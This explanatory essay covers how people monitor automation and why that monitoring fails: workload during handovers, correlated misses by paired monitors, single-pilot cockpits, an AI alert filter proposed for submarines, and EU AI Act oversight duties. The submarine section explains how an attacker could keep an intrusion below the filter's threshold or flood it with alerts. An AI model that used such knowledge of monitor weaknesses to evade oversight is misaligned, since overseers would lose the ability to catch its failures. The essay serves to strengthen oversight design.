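Adaptive automation usually gives the machine more work when the person is busiest. The person needs relief then, but is also least able to check what the machine is doing.

Suppose a pilot has 80 seconds of work to do in 60 seconds. Handing a 25-second task to the machine seems to solve the problem, because 55 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.92. But the pilot also needs 3 seconds to hand the task over, 6 to check the machine's work and 5 to take the task back:

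| What the pilot does | Work | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over, checks, takes back | 69 seconds | 1.15 |
| Hands over, checks, takes back later | 64 seconds | 1.07 |
| Hands over, does not check, takes back | 63 seconds | 1.05 |
| Hands over, does not check, takes back later | 58 seconds | 0.97 |

The pilot can finish on time only by skipping the checks and leaving the machine in charge until the rush ends. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automating whenever feasible may reduce people's overall capacity to respond.

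Designers can make this less dangerous by automating tasks whose failures are obvious or do harm slowly, because people need to check those tasks less often. Designers can also return tasks to people in quiet periods, so that people are in the habit of checking the automation when the next busy period starts. The 1996 results make this plausible, but the participants' other tasks did not get harder after the manual period, so nobody knows whether the habit would last under a heavier workload.

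### Who should decide on the switch?

A person who decides when a task passes to or from the automation can prepare for the change. But deciding takes attention, and people who need help may not ask for it. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also described in Morrison's report, tired people whose performance was getting worse used the automation less often.

A machine can instead suggest the switch and wait for the person to agree. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) compared this with switches that the machine imposed. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress and picked the task whose automation would help most. Aviators understood the situation much better across switches they had agreed to than across imposed ones. They also relied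 on the automation more appropriately and spent less time needlessly watching a task it was handling.

The model could predict workload five seconds ahead because it worked from the script of the session, which it would not have in an aircraft. Vogl and colleagues used this approach because real-time estimates from signals such as heart rate and pupil size are still too noisy. Even a system that normally asks for the pilot's consent needs a rule for when the pilot does not respond, for example because they are unconscious.

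Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. The pooled standardised improvements were about 0.50 for workload, 0.35 for performance and 0.30 for safety measures such as catching critical events. Systems that switched in response to the person's state did best, while those that waited for performance to drop did worst and, in some experiments, made people more tired and anxious.

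Johnson compared adaptive automation with a mixture of fixed automation and manual control, so some of the improvement may come from having automation at all. The confidence intervals for all three measures also extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which suggests that the figures are heavily rounded, since the outcomes come from different sets of studies.

### Two monitors

Instead of moving the task, a company can add a second monitor. If two monitors each miss 10% of failures, and one monitor's misses have nothing to do with the other's, they both miss:

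10% × 10% = 1%

In practice, the failures that one monitor misses are often harder for the other to catch too. The general rule is:

missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 10% × 50% = 5%, five times as many. Testing each monitor alone would not reveal this, because the second monitor's overall miss rate could still be 10%. Out of 1,000 failures, for example, it might miss 50 of the 100 that the first missed and 50 of the other 900.

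Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. On this result, if one person misses 10% of problems, adding a second person leaves the miss rate at 10%. A second person may still help slightly, since an experiment can fail to detect a small benefit.

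Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing unreported problems.

Two people can miss the same failure because they read the same display, or because each counts on the other to check. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested the second possibility. People searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards. People who believed they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five.

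The two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same amount of each image, according to The Psychologist. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. Similarly, the students in the previous section opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. A company that checked only whether inspectors had looked at every board would not notice the problem.

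The second check was still worth having. People working alone missed 16% of these defects, and people working with the robot missed 34%. If the robot misses 10% of all defects, adding a person who relies on it lowers the miss rate to 3.4%, and adding one who searches as if alone lowers it to 1.6%.

The effect might be larger in a factory, because the participants worked for about 90 minutes and knew that researchers were watching. Onnasch expects people to lose more motivation over longer shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* But each person's score rests on only five defects, and the participants did not work directly with the robot and only saw its work.

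Two monitors are more likely to catch each other's misses if they use different information. One pilot could watch the autopilot's display while the other checks airspeed and altitude on separate instruments. A machine can also be the second monitor and does not get bored, but it needs its own sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, the stall warning and MCAS relied on the same bad sensor, so the warning gave the crew no independent check on the software.

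### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Some manufacturers and airlines want to cut costs by having only one pilot in the cockpit for some or all of a flight. Reitsma's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (2025), cites research showing that a single pilot completes checklists more slowly than two pilots and makes worse decisions.

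Reitsma tried to save time by automating checklists for faults. The pilot reads the checklist and starts the automation, which carries out a series of steps. Reitsma estimated that a machine could do 39% of checklist items, and completion times in a simulator fell by about as much as expected from this estimate. Pilots chose what to do next about as well as with the ordinary checklist, but with either version they sometimes decided without fully understanding the hazards or the rules that applied.

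The next experiment therefore tested displays that show how a fault or bad weather limits where the aircraft can go. Thirty-two airline pilots used them in four scenarios. Their decisions were no faster, but they were better informed, partly because the displays drew hazardous weather on a map. Existing weather messages give coordinates, which pilots often matched to the wrong place.

The displays also used colours to mark airports and airspace, and some pilots avoided marked areas without finding out why they were marked. A second pilot might have asked, but Skitka's findings on crews are a reason not to rely on that. Reitsma concludes that such tools could help two-pilot crews and pilots flying alone, but "can never fully replace a highly experienced crew member".

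The thesis covers getting through the work more than catching automation failures. If each pilot misses 10% of such failures, a two-pilot crew misses between 1% and 10%, depending on how independently the pilots check. Removing one pilot could therefore increase missed failures as much as tenfold or make no difference. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two-pilot crews and single pilots the same silent failures during quiet cruise and busy approaches.

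### Hiding alerts from a busy operator

A machine can also select which alerts reach a person. In one industry survey, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite this survey in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* and propose a filter for submarines that shows fewer alerts when the operator is busy.

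The operator in the proposal is a fire control technician, who tracks nearby ships and plans the use of weapons. The technician would also monitor a network of nearly a thousand devices. A sign that an intruder has taken over a computer can appear in the same list as a notice about old printer software. Some alerts never clear, so operators learn to ignore the list.

The filter would use information that the submarine already records instead of sensors on the technician's body. It makes two separate estimates:

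- load: high if, for example, there is a torpedo in the water, the submarine is tracking more than 15 contacts, or it has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour
- exposure: high if the submarine is communicating with the outside, which gives an attacker a way in

High load raises the threshold for showing low-value alerts to a person, and high exposure lowers it. The AI handles and records the remaining alerts. If an alert reaches a person, the system might have the technician check one step of the AI's reasoning or all of it. It could also send the alert to specialists on shore, but only when the submarine can communicate.

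The risk is that the filter hides the alert that matters. Suppose a technician with a full list catches 25% of real attacks, but catches 90% of those on a short list. The filter helps if:

share of real attacks it shows × 90% > 25%

The system therefore has to show at least 28% of real attacks, a seemingly low requirement. An attacker who learned the rules could still keep every step of an attack below the threshold for showing alerts, and the technician would have no chance of seeing it. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from the load estimate because an attacker might influence them. But they list alert volume as an input to their estimate of the operator's capacity, so an attacker might set off hundreds of harmless alerts to make the system hide more.

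The proposal includes two safeguards. People can later inspect every alert the AI handled, and the system regularly makes the technician review some of them. These forced reviews are similar to giving the gauges back and raise the same difficulty, because they add work in a busy period and may come too late in a quiet one.

Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that the submarine's surroundings predict how well people review alerts. They call this a hypothesis, and the thresholds are also provisional. Testing the claim would mean recording how many planted attacks technicians catch in different conditions, then checking whether the load estimate predicts their misses better than the AI's confidence does.

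### Does it help to make the automation visible?

People might monitor automation better if they could see what it was doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested this with licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. In the first two of three experiments, crews appeared to perform better when displays showed the activity of small automatic devices around the plant, such as controllers and protection systems.

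The benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, in which automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing. A display showing that a controller has closed a valve is simple to interpret, but when automation works through a procedure, the crew has to compare its plan, its current step and the conditions for the next step with the state of the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to this kind of automation.

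Vogl and colleagues found that displays explaining what the automation was doing and why raised aviators' workload, and that aviators using them monitored the other systems less well. Aviators understood and predicted events better with plainer displays. The best combination was a plain display and task handovers that the aviator had to approve, and the worst was a detailed display and handovers that the machine imposed.

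The extra panel gave aviators one more thing to read while they were doing four tasks, so Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only on demand or in certain phases of flight. This is reasonable advice about layout, but using it to justify hiding automation altogether would be risky. Understanding and workload are only indirect signs of whether someone will catch a failure. The Lion Air crew also could not have asked for an explanation of software they did not know about.

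### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

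When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows that a colleague has accepted the match is more likely to repeat the colleague's mistake.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own European safety rules, and the Act exempts military systems such as the submarine filter.

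Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but it sets no limit on an overseer's workload and no minimum time for a decision. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act does not specify this.

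The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a company asks a trained employee to review 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift. The employee knows about automation bias and can reject any recommendation, but has only 72 seconds for each one. If a proper check takes three minutes, the time-pressure ratio is 2.5, and the employee can properly check at most 160 of the 400. An inspector would discover this only by asking how long a proper check takes and how many checks the employee has to do per shift.
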